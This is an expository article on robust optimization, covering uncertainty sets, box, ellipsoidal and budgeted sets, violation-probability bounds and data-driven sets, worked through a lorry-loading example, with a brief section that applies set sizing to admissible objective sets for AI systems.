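# Uncertainty sets and the price of robustness, and what they teach about sizing sets of admissible AI objectives

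## Uncertainty sets, worst-case constraints and the price of robustness

Robust optimization is a branch of operations research, the mathematics of planning and allocation, that deals with decisions made before the relevant data are known. The planner specifies a set of values the data might take, then looks for the best decision that stays acceptable for every value in that set. This doesn't require a probability distribution for the data, unlike the older method of stochastic optimization, which usually minimizes expected cost.

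*A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) dates the first published study of robust optimization, by Soyster, to 1973. Little followed for two decades. *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) traces the later surge of interest to work by Ben-Tal, Nemirovski and El Ghaoui in the late 1990s, along with faster computers and better algorithms. Planners have since applied the method to investment, energy, supply chains and medical treatment.

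### From a plan to a protected plan

An optimization problem has an objective, the quantity to maximize or minimize, and constraints, the conditions any decision must meet. Both contain data such as prices, weights and demands. The nominal value of an uncertain quantity is its best single estimate. The nominal problem uses only these estimates, and its answer is the nominal solution.

A lorry may carry up to 4,000 kg, and its crates weigh 25 kg each, give or take 10%. The objective is to maximise the number of crates, and the only constraint is the weight limit. If every crate weighs exactly 25 kg, the nominal solution is 160 crates, which weigh 4,000 kg and leave no margin for heavier crates.

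The planner next chooses an uncertainty set, the collection of data values against which the decision must hold. Suppose each crate may weigh anything from 22.5 to 27.5 kg regardless of the others, so that all of them may be heavy at once. This is called a box set because, with two crates, the possible pairs of weights fill a square. The robust counterpart is the ordinary optimization problem that results from requiring the constraint to hold for every member of the set. There are infinitely many such constraints, one for each combination of weights, but the planner needs to check only the heaviest combination, because a lorry that is legal when every crate weighs 27.5 kg is legal in every other case. The number of crates times 27.5 kg must therefore stay within 4,000 kg. This allows 145 crates, which weigh at most 3,987.5 kg; one more could bring the load to 4,015 kg. The robust plan carries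 15 fewer crates than the nominal plan, a loss of about 9%.

In bigger problems, the worst combination depends on the decision, so the planner cannot look it up in advance. Gorissen and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. In the first, the planner writes the worst case as a small maximization problem inside the constraint and replaces it with its dual, a minimization problem with the same optimal value. The planner can then drop the minimization, because a single dual solution that satisfies the constraint is enough, and this leaves a finite list of conditions. In the second, the planner solves the problem for the nominal data alone, searches the uncertainty set for the values that make the solution violate the constraints most, adds those values to the list and solves again. This process often converges after a few rounds.

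In the basic theory, the decision maker is responsible for the consequences only when the data fall inside the uncertainty set. A load of 145 crates is safe for any mixture of weights up to 27.5 kg, but the calculation gives no guarantee for a consignment of 30 kg crates.

The way a constraint is written can also make it too strict, as Gorissen and colleagues show with a small example. Let *x* be the decision and let the uncertain number ζ lie between −1 and 1. If the constraint (2 + ζ)*x* ≤ 1 must hold for every ζ, *x* can be at most one third. A textbook method turns such an inequality into an equation by adding a spare variable *s* ≥ 0, giving (2 + ζ)*x* + *s* = 1. The two forms are equivalent when the data are certain. But if *s* is fixed in advance and the equation must hold for every ζ, the only solution is *x* = 0, which means doing nothing, even though ζ is no more uncertain than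 before.

### When the objective is uncertain

The lorry's uncertain data appear in a constraint. In many other problems the uncertain data appear in the objective, because the planner knows which decisions are allowed but not what they will cost. The same method handles these problems once the uncertainty is moved into a constraint. To do this, the planner introduces a new variable *t* and minimizes it, subject to the constraint that the decision costs at most *t* for every set of prices in the uncertainty set. The new objective, *t*, contains no uncertain data. At the solution, *t* equals the worst-case cost of the chosen decision.

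The mathematics is the same whether the uncertainty is in a constraint or in the objective, but the consequences differ. Overloading a lorry breaks a rule, while a bill above forecast only means that the plan costs more than expected.

In *Robust Procurement Planning for Community Choice Aggregators*, Jaradat, Himelic and Patankar (2026) worked on a full-scale problem with an uncertain objective. They worked with a local public body in California that buys electricity for its residents and must decide how much solar, wind and storage to build by 2035. At forecast prices, the nominal plan raises solar capacity from about 900 megawatts to more than 3,200. Under this plan, the body sells more power than it buys from 2026 onward, and those sales pay for part of the expansion. Much of the plan therefore depends on the price forecast.

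The plan allowed for a range around each hourly price, based on six price projections from the buyer. Import prices could only rise and export prices could only fall. The average allowance for imports widened from about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2025 to more than $34 in 2035. A cap limited how many prices could go wrong together. As the cap was loosened, the plan built less solar and exported much less, but imports hardly changed and it still met every clean-energy requirement. Its cost rose by about 14% once 28% of the prices could go wrong together, and the increase levelled off at about 15%.

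### Price, violation probability and out-of-sample cost

People discussing a robust plan tend to run three different quantities together.

The price of robustness is the loss in the nominal objective value that the planner accepts in exchange for protection. For the lorry, it is the 9%. In *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025) define it for chemical plants as the performance that the robust design gives up when run under nominal conditions.

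Gorissen and colleagues define the price of robustness differently, comparing the robust solution in its worst case with the nominal solution at nominal values. The two definitions agree when only the constraints are uncertain, since the number of crates on the lorry is the same whatever they weigh. They differ when the objective is uncertain, and Gorissen and colleagues advise against using theirs in that case, because it compares one plan in a bad future with another plan in the expected one. The same objection seems to apply to the California figure, which Jaradat and colleagues compute from the optimal cost of the robust model, whose objective includes the allowance for bad prices. The loss at forecast prices alone cannot be larger than their 15% and may be a good deal smaller.

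The violation probability is the chance that a decision breaks a constraint once the real data are known. The price doesn't determine it, and computing it requires an assumption about how the data vary. If the total weight is equally likely to be above or below its estimate, the lorry with 160 crates is overweight on half its trips. With 145 crates it is never overweight, provided the 10% margin is right.

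The violation probability also differs from the chance that the data fall outside the set. If the set contains only the nominal value and the data are continuous, the true value has zero chance of being in the set. Yet Gorissen and colleagues show that, when the errors are independent and centred on the estimate, a linear constraint that is just met at the nominal value still holds half the time. This is because many values outside the set still satisfy the constraint, as when crates weigh less than estimated and the lorry stays within its load limit.

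The out-of-sample cost is the cost of a decision on data that was not used to choose it. This is usually what the planner cares about, and it can fall when the price of robustness rises. In the lorry example, suppose each crate earns £10 and an overweight lorry incurs a £400 fine. The nominal plan earns £1,600 before fines, but it incurs the fine on half its trips, so it averages £1,400. The protected plan earns £1,450 every time, so it makes more money on average despite its 9% price of robustness. With a £300 fine the two plans would tie, and with a smaller fine the nominal plan would earn more, even though it would still break the weight limit on half its trips.

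The on-paper figure misleads because the planner picked the nominal solution for looking best on the estimates, so any error that makes a decision look better also makes the planner more likely to choose it. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) gives the standard derivation: if a planner chooses the decision with the lowest average cost on a sample, that average tends to understate the decision's true cost. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (Kurtz and van Parys, 2026) credits Ben-Tal and Nemirovski with the observation that even a tiny forecasting error can push the actual cost far above the predicted one. The price of robustness compares plans at those same estimates, where no other permitted plan can beat the nominal solution. It can therefore never be negative, and on its own it cannot show which plan will cost less in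 use.

An earlier version of the survey, Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis (2007), *Theory and applications of Robust Optimization*, reports simulations of a warehouse that must order stock before demand is known. The simulations compared a robust policy with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the last period using an assumed distribution of demand. The two did about equally well when that distribution was correct. When the planner knew only the mean and variance of demand, the robust policy outperformed dynamic programming by 10 to 13% as demand became more variable.

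The 2010 survey has a similar result for a portfolio of ten assets, built from 300 months of returns. On the original data, an exact probabilistic model had a lower chance of losing money than the robust ones, but by no more than two or three percentage points. When Bertsimas and colleagues randomly changed every return by up to 2%, at least one robust portfolio did better than the exact one at each level of expected return they tried. This was a single random trial, although they describe it as typical.

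By contrast, the robust plan cost more on average when Gorissen and colleagues tested a retailer who commits to orders months ahead. They drew 500 demand patterns evenly from a box around the forecast. In one data set, where demand could move 50% either way, the nominal plan cost 16,002 on average and the robust plan 21,564, about a third more, though the robust plan's costs varied less than half as much. In the other data set, with a 10% margin, the averages were 816 and 861. The forecast sat in the exact middle of the simulated demand, which favours a nominal plan about as much as a test can, whereas the warehouse planner had the wrong distribution. A robust plan seems likely to save money on average where the model is wrong or a miss is expensive, and to cost more than it saves where the forecast is well centred and misses are cheap.

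### Shape and size

Two choices fix an uncertainty set. Its shape determines which deviations can happen together, and its size determines how far they can go.

The box around the crate weights is the right shape if a faulty scale at the packing plant could make every crate heavy at once. If the crates vary independently, the box is far too cautious, because heavy and light crates will largely cancel out. Other shapes exclude the case where every crate is at its heaviest. An ellipsoidal set limits the combined squared size of the deviations, and a budget of uncertainty limits how many quantities can reach their worst values together.

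The shape of the set can even reverse which of two plans is judged safer, so a claim that a decision is robust is incomplete unless it specifies the set. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) works through an ordering problem in which ordering 24 units gives the lowest average cost on past data, while a robust plan based on a budgeted set orders 18. Under a differently shaped set, ordering 18 is less robust than ordering 24.

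Bertsimas and colleagues give a rough rule that a larger uncertainty set worsens the objective value but lowers the chance of loss. Past some point, enlarging the set further has no useful benefit. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) warns that a carelessly chosen set for quantities that can only be positive, such as weights, can include zero or negative values. The robust counterpart then becomes needlessly cautious or has no solution.

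Kurtz and van Parys see the same danger in forecasts from machine learning, which are often accurate but come with provable error bounds many times larger than the typical error. A set wide enough to match the provable bound makes the robust problem practically useless. In their example, a firm places a depot to serve customers whose locations it can only predict. As the set grows, the best site moves away from the predicted customers, and once the set admits every possible pattern of customers, the best site is the centre of the map regardless of the forecast.

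In practice, planners adjust the uncertainty set iteratively. Gorissen and colleagues recommend solving the nominal problem first and checking whether its solution is already robust enough. If it isn't, the planner solves the robust counterpart, then revises the set if the result looks too cautious. *A unified approach to inverse robust optimization problems* (2021) reverses the procedure: the planner decides how much loss in performance to accept, then finds the largest set that keeps the loss within that limit. A haulier willing to give up ten crates would load 150, which is safe as long as no crate weighs more than about 26.7 kg, a margin of just under 7%.

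### Sets of objectives for AI systems

The designer of an AI system faces a similar question of size when nobody can write down exactly what the system should pursue. Suppose several objective functions all count as acceptable readings of what people want from it. Together they form the admissible value set, and the system must do well on each of them. An option's guaranteed gain is the smallest improvement it gives, across the whole set, over the default action, such as changing nothing or passing the matter to a person. Adding another objective can lower an option's guaranteed gain but never raise it. The inaction threshold is the set size at which no available option has a positive guaranteed gain, leaving only the default. The lorry loses its crates a few at a time as the margin widens, but a set of objectives can run out of options much faster, because one added objective that counts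 an action as harmful is enough to rule that action out.

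## Theorems on shape and size: box, ellipsoid and budget

The classical theorems about uncertainty sets concern a single linear constraint, such as the lorry's weight limit. In symbols it reads

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b,

where the x's are the decisions, b is the limit, and each coefficient aⱼ is a nominal value that may be wrong by up to dⱼ in either direction. For the lorry, every aⱼ is 25 kg, every dⱼ is 2.5 kg, and xⱼ is 1 if crate j goes on board and 0 if it stays behind. A robust plan leaves a margin below b to absorb the errors. The box, the ellipsoid and the budget differ in how they calculate that margin.

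Ben-Tal and Nemirovski's *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* shows that the robust counterpart treats each constraint separately, so it ignores any link between coefficients in different constraints. In their example, two non-negative numbers x₁ and x₂ must add up to 1 and satisfy both ax₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₁ + cx₂ ≥ 1. The data a and c each lie between ½ and 1½ and always sum to 2, so at least one of them is always 1 or more, and every case has a solution. The robust counterpart has none, because the first constraint must hold at a = ½ and the second at c = ½, even though the two never occur together. When there are no such links and the allowed decisions are bounded, the robust plan has the same objective value as the best plan for the worst single case.

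### The box

*Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming* (Soyster, 1973) covers problems in which the columns of data are uncertain. A column lists how much of each resource one activity uses, and it may lie anywhere in its own convex set (a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points). A plan is acceptable if total use stays within the available resources for every combination of columns. When each resource has a simple upper limit, the problem becomes an ordinary linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which every resource-use coefficient takes its largest possible value.

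For the single constraint, the margin is

d₁|x₁| + d₂|x₂| + … + dₙ|xₙ|.

With n crates this is 2.5n kg, which is why the lorry ended up with 145 crates. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski call the model extremely conservative because it sets every entry to its worst value at once.

### The ellipsoid

To exclude that case, let ζⱼ be the error in coefficient j as a share of dⱼ, so that it lies between −1 and 1. The ellipsoidal set then consists of all errors with

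ζ₁² + ζ₂² + … + ζₙ² ≤ Ω².

The number Ω sets the size. The worst errors in this set are proportional to the terms dⱼxⱼ, so they fall most heavily on the coefficients that matter most to the plan. The margin is then

Ω √(d₁²x₁² + d₂²x₂² + … + dₙ²xₙ²).

For n crates, the ellipsoid margin is 2.5Ω√n kg, which grows with the square root of n, while the box margin grows in proportion to n.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, connect the ellipsoid to engineers' habit of leaving a margin of a few standard deviations. A planner who knows the averages and covariances of the coefficients can calculate the average and standard deviation of the constraint's left side for any given plan. Requiring the average plus, say, three standard deviations to stay below the limit is exactly the robust counterpart for an ellipsoid built from the covariances. They note that El Ghaoui, Oustry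 and Lebret had developed the robust counterpart in parallel, mainly for semidefinite programs, a more general class of problems.

They also give an example where protection barely worsens performance under the intended load. A cantilever arm is a frame of thin bars fixed at one end, and its compliance measures how far it gives under a load. The best design for one intended load has a compliance of 1, but a stray force a tenth as strong can raise it above 3,360. They designed the robust arm for every load in the smallest ellipsoid that contains the intended load and all stray loads of that size. This arm has a compliance of 1.0024 under the intended load, so the price of robustness is 0.24%. Its worst-case compliance under stray loads is 1.003. They attribute this to applied problems often having a large set of nearly optimal solutions. The nominal calculation picks one at the edge of that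 set, where a small error does great damage, while the robust calculation picks one from the interior.

### The budget

The ellipsoid's square root makes the problem nonlinear. In *The Price of Robustness*, Bertsimas and Sim (2001) wanted a comparable saving from a model that stays linear. They reasoned that the coefficients are unlikely to all reach their worst values together, so they protect the plan fully against any Γ of the n coefficients doing so. Γ = 0 gives the nominal problem and Γ = n gives the box. Γ need not be a whole number. At Γ = 8.2, eight coefficients reach their worst values and a ninth moves a fifth of the way to its own.

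The derivation starts from the worst subset. For a given plan, the margin must cover the Γ coefficients that can do the most damage:

margin = the largest total of dⱼ|xⱼ| over all subsets of Γ coefficients.

Writing out one constraint per subset is hopeless. With 156 crates and Γ = 30, there are more than 10³¹ subsets.

A small linear program gives the same number. Let uⱼ be the share of its full deviation that coefficient j uses up. Then the margin is the answer to

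maximize Σ dⱼ|xⱼ|uⱼ, subject to Σ uⱼ ≤ Γ and 0 ≤ uⱼ ≤ 1.

The best choice sets uⱼ to 1 for the Γ largest terms and to 0 for the rest, which recovers the worst subset.

The dual of this program is

minimize Γλ + Σ pⱼ, subject to λ + pⱼ ≥ dⱼ|xⱼ|, λ ≥ 0 and pⱼ ≥ 0.

Here λ is a fixed amount counted once for each unit of the budget Γ, and pⱼ is the extra amount added for any coefficient whose damage exceeds λ. Suppose three coefficients can cause damage of 5, 3 and 2, and Γ is 2. The worst pair causes damage of 8. The dual gives the same total with λ = 3 and p₁ = 2, since 2 × 3 + 2 = 8.

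The last step puts the dual into the original constraint, which becomes

Σ aⱼxⱼ + Γλ + Σ pⱼ ≤ b,

together with the conditions on λ and pⱼ. The minimization drops out as before, because one permitted choice of λ and pⱼ that fits under b is enough. The absolute values go as well, once a new variable yⱼ replaces |xⱼ| and the conditions −yⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ yⱼ join the list. Everything left is linear, at the cost of roughly one extra variable and one extra constraint per uncertain coefficient.

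The solution also gives the effect of slightly more protection, since a small increase in Γ lowers the objective at a rate of λ times the constraint's shadow price, which is the gain from one more unit of b. For the lorry, λ is 2.5 kg and an extra kilogram of capacity adds 1/25 of a crate, so the load falls by a tenth of a crate per unit of Γ.

### How large the set must be

Nothing so far determines Ω or Γ. The theorems that set them assume that the errors are independent and that each is symmetric around zero within its range. For the ellipsoid, a mean of zero is enough in place of symmetry. The planner needs to know nothing else about the errors' distribution.

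Under these assumptions, the ellipsoidal plan violates the constraint with probability at most exp(−Ω²/2). Bertsimas and Sim credit this bound to *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000). *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (Nemirovski, 2012) proves it in a few lines. Let wⱼ = dⱼxⱼ, and let W be the square root of the sum of the wⱼ². The plan can violate the constraint only if Σ ζⱼwⱼ exceeds ΩW.

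1. For any t > 0, the chance of this is at most the average of exp(t Σ ζⱼwⱼ) divided by exp(tΩW). This is Markov's inequality: a positive quantity can exceed k times its average at most one time in k.
2. The exponential of a sum is a product. Because the errors are independent, the average of the product is the product of the averages.
3. Each of those averages is at most exp(t²wⱼ²/2), so the whole bound is exp(t²W²/2 − tΩW).
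4. Choosing t = Ω/W turns this into exp(−Ω²/2).

A 1% limit on the violation probability needs Ω ≈ 3.03, however many coefficients there are. The resulting set is surprisingly small. Suppose each of 156 crates is exactly 2.5 kg too heavy or too light. Measured in the ζ's, the true weights always lie √156 ≈ 12.5 from the nominal point, so the ellipsoid, whose radius is 3.03, never contains them. The lorry is still legal at least 99% of the time. Nemirovski points out that a set required to contain the data with high probability would be far larger and would worsen the optimal value far more.

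For the budget, the corresponding bound is exp(−Γ²/(2n)). A coefficient outside the worst subset can do no more damage than any coefficient inside it. A violation therefore requires the weighted errors, with weights of at most 1, to add up to at least Γ, and the bound on that probability follows from the same exponential argument.

Bertsimas and Sim also prove a sharper bound. Toss n fair coins, scoring +1 for heads and −1 for tails. When Γ is a whole number and n + Γ is even, the violation probability is at most the chance that the total reaches Γ; for other values of Γ the bound interpolates between neighbouring cases. No better bound is possible without more information, because there are errors that attain it: each sits at one end of its range or the other with equal probability, and all matter equally. For large n the bound is close to 1 − Φ((Γ − 1)/√n), where Φ is the cumulative distribution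 of the standard normal curve. That curve exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time, which gives the square-root rule

Γ ≈ 1 + 2.33√n for a violation probability of 1%.

Bertsimas and Sim tabulate the Γ that guarantees a violation probability below 1%. The last column shows the sharper figure as a share of n.

| Uncertain coefficients (n) | Γ from exp(−Γ²/2n) | Γ from the sharper bound | Share of n |
|---|---|---|---|
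| 5 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| 10 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 82% |
| 100 | 30.3 | 24.3 | 24% |
| 200 | 42.9 | 33.9 | 17% |
| 2,000 | 135.7 | 105 | 5% |

With five uncertain coefficients, a plan that must hold 99% of the time needs as much protection as the box gives. Five independent errors can all land at their worst ends with probability 1/32, or about 3%, so the plan has to survive that case. Errors cancel reliably only when there are many of them. Bertsimas and Sim give this as the reason the price of robustness stayed high in one of their test problems, where no constraint has more than 29 uncertain coefficients.

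The lorry has enough crates to benefit. Under a 1% budget, n crates must satisfy

25n + 2.5(1 + 2.33√n) ≤ 4,000.

The left side of the constraint is about 3,975 kg for 156 crates and half a kilogram over the limit for 157. The ellipsoid with Ω = 3.03 also allows 156 crates, at about 3,995 kg. The price of robustness falls from 9% under the box to 2.5%. Because the number of crates must be whole, 156 crates at their nominal weights leave 100 kg to spare, enough for 40 of them to be at their heaviest. The sharper bound on the violation probability is then about 0.1%.

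Each of these bounds applies to a single constraint. A planner who wants m constraints to hold together can divide the permitted probability of violation by m, as Nemirovski suggests. Ω grows slowly with m because the probability enters the formula only through a logarithm. Limiting the joint probability of violation to at most 1% for 100 constraints raises Ω from 3.03 to about 4.29.

### One faulty scale

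The proof uses independence only in its second step, but the whole saving depends on it. Suppose the packing plant weighs every crate on one scale that reads 10% light. All 156 crates then weigh 27.5 kg, and the load is 4,290 kg, which is 290 kg over the limit. Any shared error above 0.64 kg per crate overloads the lorry. If the scale's error is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2.5 and +2.5 kg, the lorry is overweight on 37% of its trips. The plan and the range for each crate are the same as before, but the errors are no longer independent.

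Bertsimas and Sim handle this with a factor model, in which a few independent sources drive all the errors. The true value of coefficient j becomes

aⱼ + g₁ⱼη₁ + g₂ⱼη₂ + … ,

where each source ηₖ lies between −1 and 1 and gₖⱼ is its effect on coefficient j. The budget now limits how many sources reach their worst values. The effect of a source on the whole constraint is |Σⱼ gₖⱼxⱼ|, and the margin covers the Γ largest of these effects. The counterpart is still a linear program and the same violation bounds hold, with the number of sources in place of n.

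A single scale is one source of error, so Γ must be 1 and the lorry can again carry only 145 crates. With ten independent scales, each weighing a tenth of the crates, the table gives Γ = 8.2 and the lorry can carry 147. If a single scale accounts for up to 1 kg of each crate's error and the crate's own variation for up to 1.5 kg, there is one more source than there are crates. The worst subset always includes the scale, which can add 1 kg to every crate, and about 29 of the individual variations. The lorry can then carry 152 crates.

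The ellipsoid can allow for dependence through the covariances, and the effect can be large even when the dependence looks weak. If each crate is equally likely to be 2.5 kg too heavy or too light, and any two crates have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the total weight of 156 crates is about four times what it would be under independence. At the same number of standard deviations, the margin rises from 95 kg to about 385 kg, which is almost as large as the box's 390 kg.

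So the square-root rule should use the number of independent sources of error, which may be tiny even in a model with thousands of uncertain coefficients. Nemirovski notes that the box is the only one of these shapes whose guarantee doesn't rely on independence. A planner who can neither defend that assumption nor model the dependence has no sound basis for choosing a set smaller than the box.

Nemirovski has a more general reservation about sizing sets by probability. A violation rate of 1% makes sense for a lorry that leaves every morning, but it is harder to interpret for a one-off action. The range of a quantity is also usually easier to establish than its distribution. And a planner who distrusts a 15% range can protect against 30%, much as a civil engineer makes a beam thicker than the calculations require. Probabilities can't all be increased in this way because they must add up to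 one, so making some events more likely makes others less likely.

### Ellipsoid against budget

For identical crates, the two shapes give the same margin if the planner sizes both with the exponential bounds, which means setting Γ = Ω√n. For other plans, either shape can give the larger margin.

The budget's margin is largest relative to the ellipsoid's when exactly Γ coefficients matter, all equally. The budget then covers each of them in full, while the ellipsoid allows for some cancelling. The ratio between the two margins is √(n/Γ), which Bertsimas and Sim prove is the maximum. This ratio grows like n to the power ¼. With a 1% limit, the budget's margin can be 2.2 times the ellipsoid's for 200 uncertain coefficients and 5.7 times for 10,000.

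The ellipsoid gives too large a margin when one coefficient dominates. At Ω = 3.03, it counts a single crate as 32.6 kg, although the crate cannot weigh more than 27.5 kg. The ellipsoid's margin is at most √(1 + Ω²) times the budget's, about 3.2 times at the 1% level, and this bound does not grow with n. When the terms dⱼxⱼ are random and spread evenly, both margins grow like √n. Bertsimas and Sim call their comparison inconclusive and think computation on real problems should settle it.

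Cutting off the parts of the ellipsoid outside the box removes the ellipsoid's weakness, and Nemirovski shows that the violation bound still holds. When the exponential formulas determine both sizes, the combined set lies inside the budgeted set with the same guarantee. The budgeted set lies inside the box, so the combined set is never more cautious than either. At the 1% level, all three are identical when there are nine or fewer uncertain coefficients.

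Nemirovski uses an investment problem to show how much the ranking matters. One of the 200 assets is a bank deposit that pays 5%. The others have independent returns averaging between 5% and 35%, with wider ranges for the higher averages. The goal is to maximize the return that the portfolio will reach with a probability of at least 99.5%. Under the box, every risky asset might return less than the deposit, so all the money stays in the bank and earns 5%. The budgeted set guarantees 10.1%, and the combined set guarantees 12.0%.

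Both of the smaller sets were more cautious than necessary. Nemirovski simulated a million years in which each asset landed at the top or bottom of its range with equal probability. The portfolio from the combined set fell short about a tenth as often as the permitted 0.5%, and the one from the budgeted set about a fiftieth as often. Shrinking the sets until the simulated risk came just under the limit raised the returns to 14.7% and 13.95%. Part of the budgeted set's excess caution comes from the looser formula, which gave Nemirovski a Γ of 45.9. The sharper bound would give about 37, and the tuned value was 30.3. The tuned portfolios have a weaker guarantee, though, because the simulation tested only one distribution, while the original bounds cover every distribution with the stated ranges and averages.

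A budget takes less computing time than an ellipsoid. An ellipsoid turns a linear program into a conic quadratic one, which contains square roots of sums of squares. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that interior-point methods, which approach the solution through the inside of the allowed region, solve very large problems of this type. Bertsimas and Sim answer that the nonlinear form is a particular drawback when decisions must be whole numbers, as with crates. With a budget, a linear problem with whole-number decisions stays linear, and if its constraint matrix is mostly zeros, it remains so.

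When the constraints are nonlinear, the shape of the uncertainty set can determine whether the robust problem can be solved efficiently. *Robust Convex Optimization* shows that convex quadratic constraints remain tractable under a single ellipsoid, where the robust counterpart is a semidefinite program. Under a general intersection of ellipsoids, the same problem becomes NP-hard, so no efficient method solves every case unless P = NP. Linear constraints remain tractable under either set.

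### Sets as measures of risk

A planner who knows the distribution of the errors could limit the probability of violation directly, using a chance constraint. Nemirovski gives two reasons to avoid this. Calculating the probability accurately is NP-hard even when the errors are independent and uniformly distributed, and the plans that satisfy the constraint usually form a non-convex set, which makes it hard to find the best one. Planners can instead use a convex condition strict enough to guarantee the chance constraint. Nemirovski proves that, under mild assumptions, each condition in a broad family of this kind is equivalent to protecting the plan against every point of some uncertainty set.

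One of them, conditional value at risk, is familiar from finance. At the 5% level, it is the average loss over the worst 5% of cases. If the possible data are 100 equally likely past days, keeping this average loss at or below zero means keeping the loss at or below zero for every weighted average of the days in which no day has a weight above one fifth. The worst such average puts a fifth on each of the five worst days. At the 100% level, the set of these averages contains only the plain average of all the days, which is the nominal value. At the 1% level, it contains every weighted average of the days, including each single day. The size of the set therefore reflects how averse the planner is to risk.

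The link holds for a whole class of measures, which financial theorists call coherent. A coherent measure meets four conditions:

- A position that never loses more than another has no more risk.
- Adding a sure loss raises the risk by exactly that amount.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- Combining two positions never creates more risk than the two have separately.

Every coherent risk measure corresponds to an uncertainty set, and the reverse also holds. In *Constructing Risk Measures from Uncertainty Sets*, Natarajan, Pachamanova and Sim (2009) use this correspondence to build coherent risk measures from suitably defined sets and to generalize some measures already popular in finance.

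The first condition gives another reason to cut the ellipsoid down to the box. Under the plain ellipsoid at the 1% level, a crate that weighs between 22.5 and 27.5 kg is ranked as riskier than one that certainly weighs 30 kg. A set that contains only possible values of the data cannot produce this ranking.

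## Sets calibrated by statistical tests and prediction regions

The classical bounds require the planner to choose a range for each quantity and assume that the errors are independent. A planner with past data can replace part of that judgement with a statistical test. *Data-driven robust optimization* (Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus, 2018) gives a general method for turning a hypothesis test into an uncertainty set.

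1. Choose a test and keep every probability distribution that it does not reject, given the records. With a test at the 5% level, the true distribution survives 95% of the time.
2. For each possible plan, find the worst value-at-risk among the surviving distributions. The value-at-risk at level ε is the level that the constraint's left side exceeds with probability at most ε. An upper bound on the worst value will also do.
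3. Find the set whose own worst case equals that bound for every plan.

The third step works because a closed convex set is determined by how far it extends in each direction. If the bound is convex in the plan and doubles when the plan doubles, exactly one such set matches it. A plan that satisfies the constraint throughout this set has a violation probability of at most ε, unless the records were so unusual that the test rejected the true distribution. The guarantee therefore involves two probabilities, one for the next consignment and one for the records.

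### The chi-squared test, step by step

Suppose the packing plant has a single scale, so all crates in a consignment weigh the same. Out of 400 past consignments, 320 (80%) had crates of 25 kg, 72 (18%) had crates of 26 kg and 8 (2%) had crates of 27.5 kg. The haulier will accept an overloaded lorry on 5% of trips.

The chi-squared test compares these shares with a candidate distribution. Write p̂ⱼ for the observed share of weight j, pⱼ for its candidate probability and N for the number of records. With three possible weights and a test at the 5% level, the candidate survives if

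N Σ (p̂ⱼ − pⱼ)²/pⱼ ≤ 5.99.

Among the survivors, the one most dangerous to the haulier gives 27.5 kg a probability of about 4.6%, more than twice its observed share.

Value-at-risk is not convex in general, so Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus replace it here with conditional value at risk, which is convex and never smaller. If aⱼ is the j-th possible outcome, the resulting set contains every point

u = Σ qⱼaⱼ, where Σ qⱼ = 1 and 0 ≤ qⱼ ≤ pⱼ/ε for some surviving p.

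With ε at 5%, the weight qⱼ on an outcome can be up to twenty times its probability. The heaviest crates can then take a weight of 0.91, and 26 kg crates take the rest. The largest value in the set is 27.37 kg, which allows 146 crates.

More records with the same shares shrink the set:

| Past consignments | Largest surviving probability of 27.5 kg | Top of the set | Crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.0% | 27.5 kg | 145 |
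| 400 | 4.6% | 27.37 kg | 146 |
| 4,000 | 2.6% | 26.79 kg | 149 |
| No limit | 2.0% | 26.6 kg | 150 |

With 100 records the haulier loads no more than under the box, because the test cannot rule out that 27.5 kg crates turn up more than 5% of the time, and the plan must allow for them. Some caution remains even when the distribution is known exactly (last row), because of the switch to conditional value at risk. With 400 records, a load of 153 crates would be legal at 26 kg and overweight on fewer than 5% of trips under every distribution the test does not reject, but the convex bound reduces this load by seven crates. For a single uncertain number the planner could use value at risk directly, but with many, usually no uncertainty set reproduces it.

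Other tests give other shapes:

- The G-test, which compares likelihoods, replaces the chi-squared distance with relative entropy and otherwise leads to the same construction.
- A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each quantity separately, combined with an assumption that the quantities are independent, gives a set that rules out most joint extremes.
- Tests on the mean and covariance give a set close to an ellipsoid. It is wide, because many distributions share a mean and covariance: at the 5% level it must reach about 4.4 standard deviations, where a normal distribution would need 1.64.
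- A test on the extreme quantiles of each quantity, with no assumption about how they move together, gives a box.

So the records determine the set's size, but the planner still influences its shape by choosing a test and the assumptions that come with it. The chi-squared cut-off is an approximation that improves with more records. All these tests assume that future data come from the same distribution as past data, so a new scale at the packing plant would make the 400 records nearly useless.

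Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus tested their sets on portfolio management and queueing problems. In both, the sets clearly outperformed traditional robust methods when data were available.

### Why a 95% guarantee doesn't need 95% of the data

If the set is a region drawn around 95% of the past data, a plan that works throughout it will hold at least 95% of the time. But such a region is usually much larger than necessary for a linear constraint, as the ellipsoid for 156 crates suggested.

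A linear constraint depends on the data only through one weighted sum. To protect the constraint, the set only has to extend far enough in the direction of that sum's weights, whereas a region that contains 95% of the data has to allow for deviations in all directions.

The gap is easy to calculate when the uncertain quantities are independent and normal, each with a standard deviation of 1. A ball of radius 1.64 around their means then protects each linear constraint with exactly 95% probability, however many quantities there are.

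| Uncertain quantities | Share of data inside the ball of radius 1.64 | Radius needed to contain 95% of data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.45 |
| 10 | about 1% | 4.28 |
| 100 | practically none | 11.15 |

The margin in the constraint is proportional to the radius, so a planner who requires coverage leaves 2.6 times the necessary margin with ten quantities and 6.8 times with a hundred.

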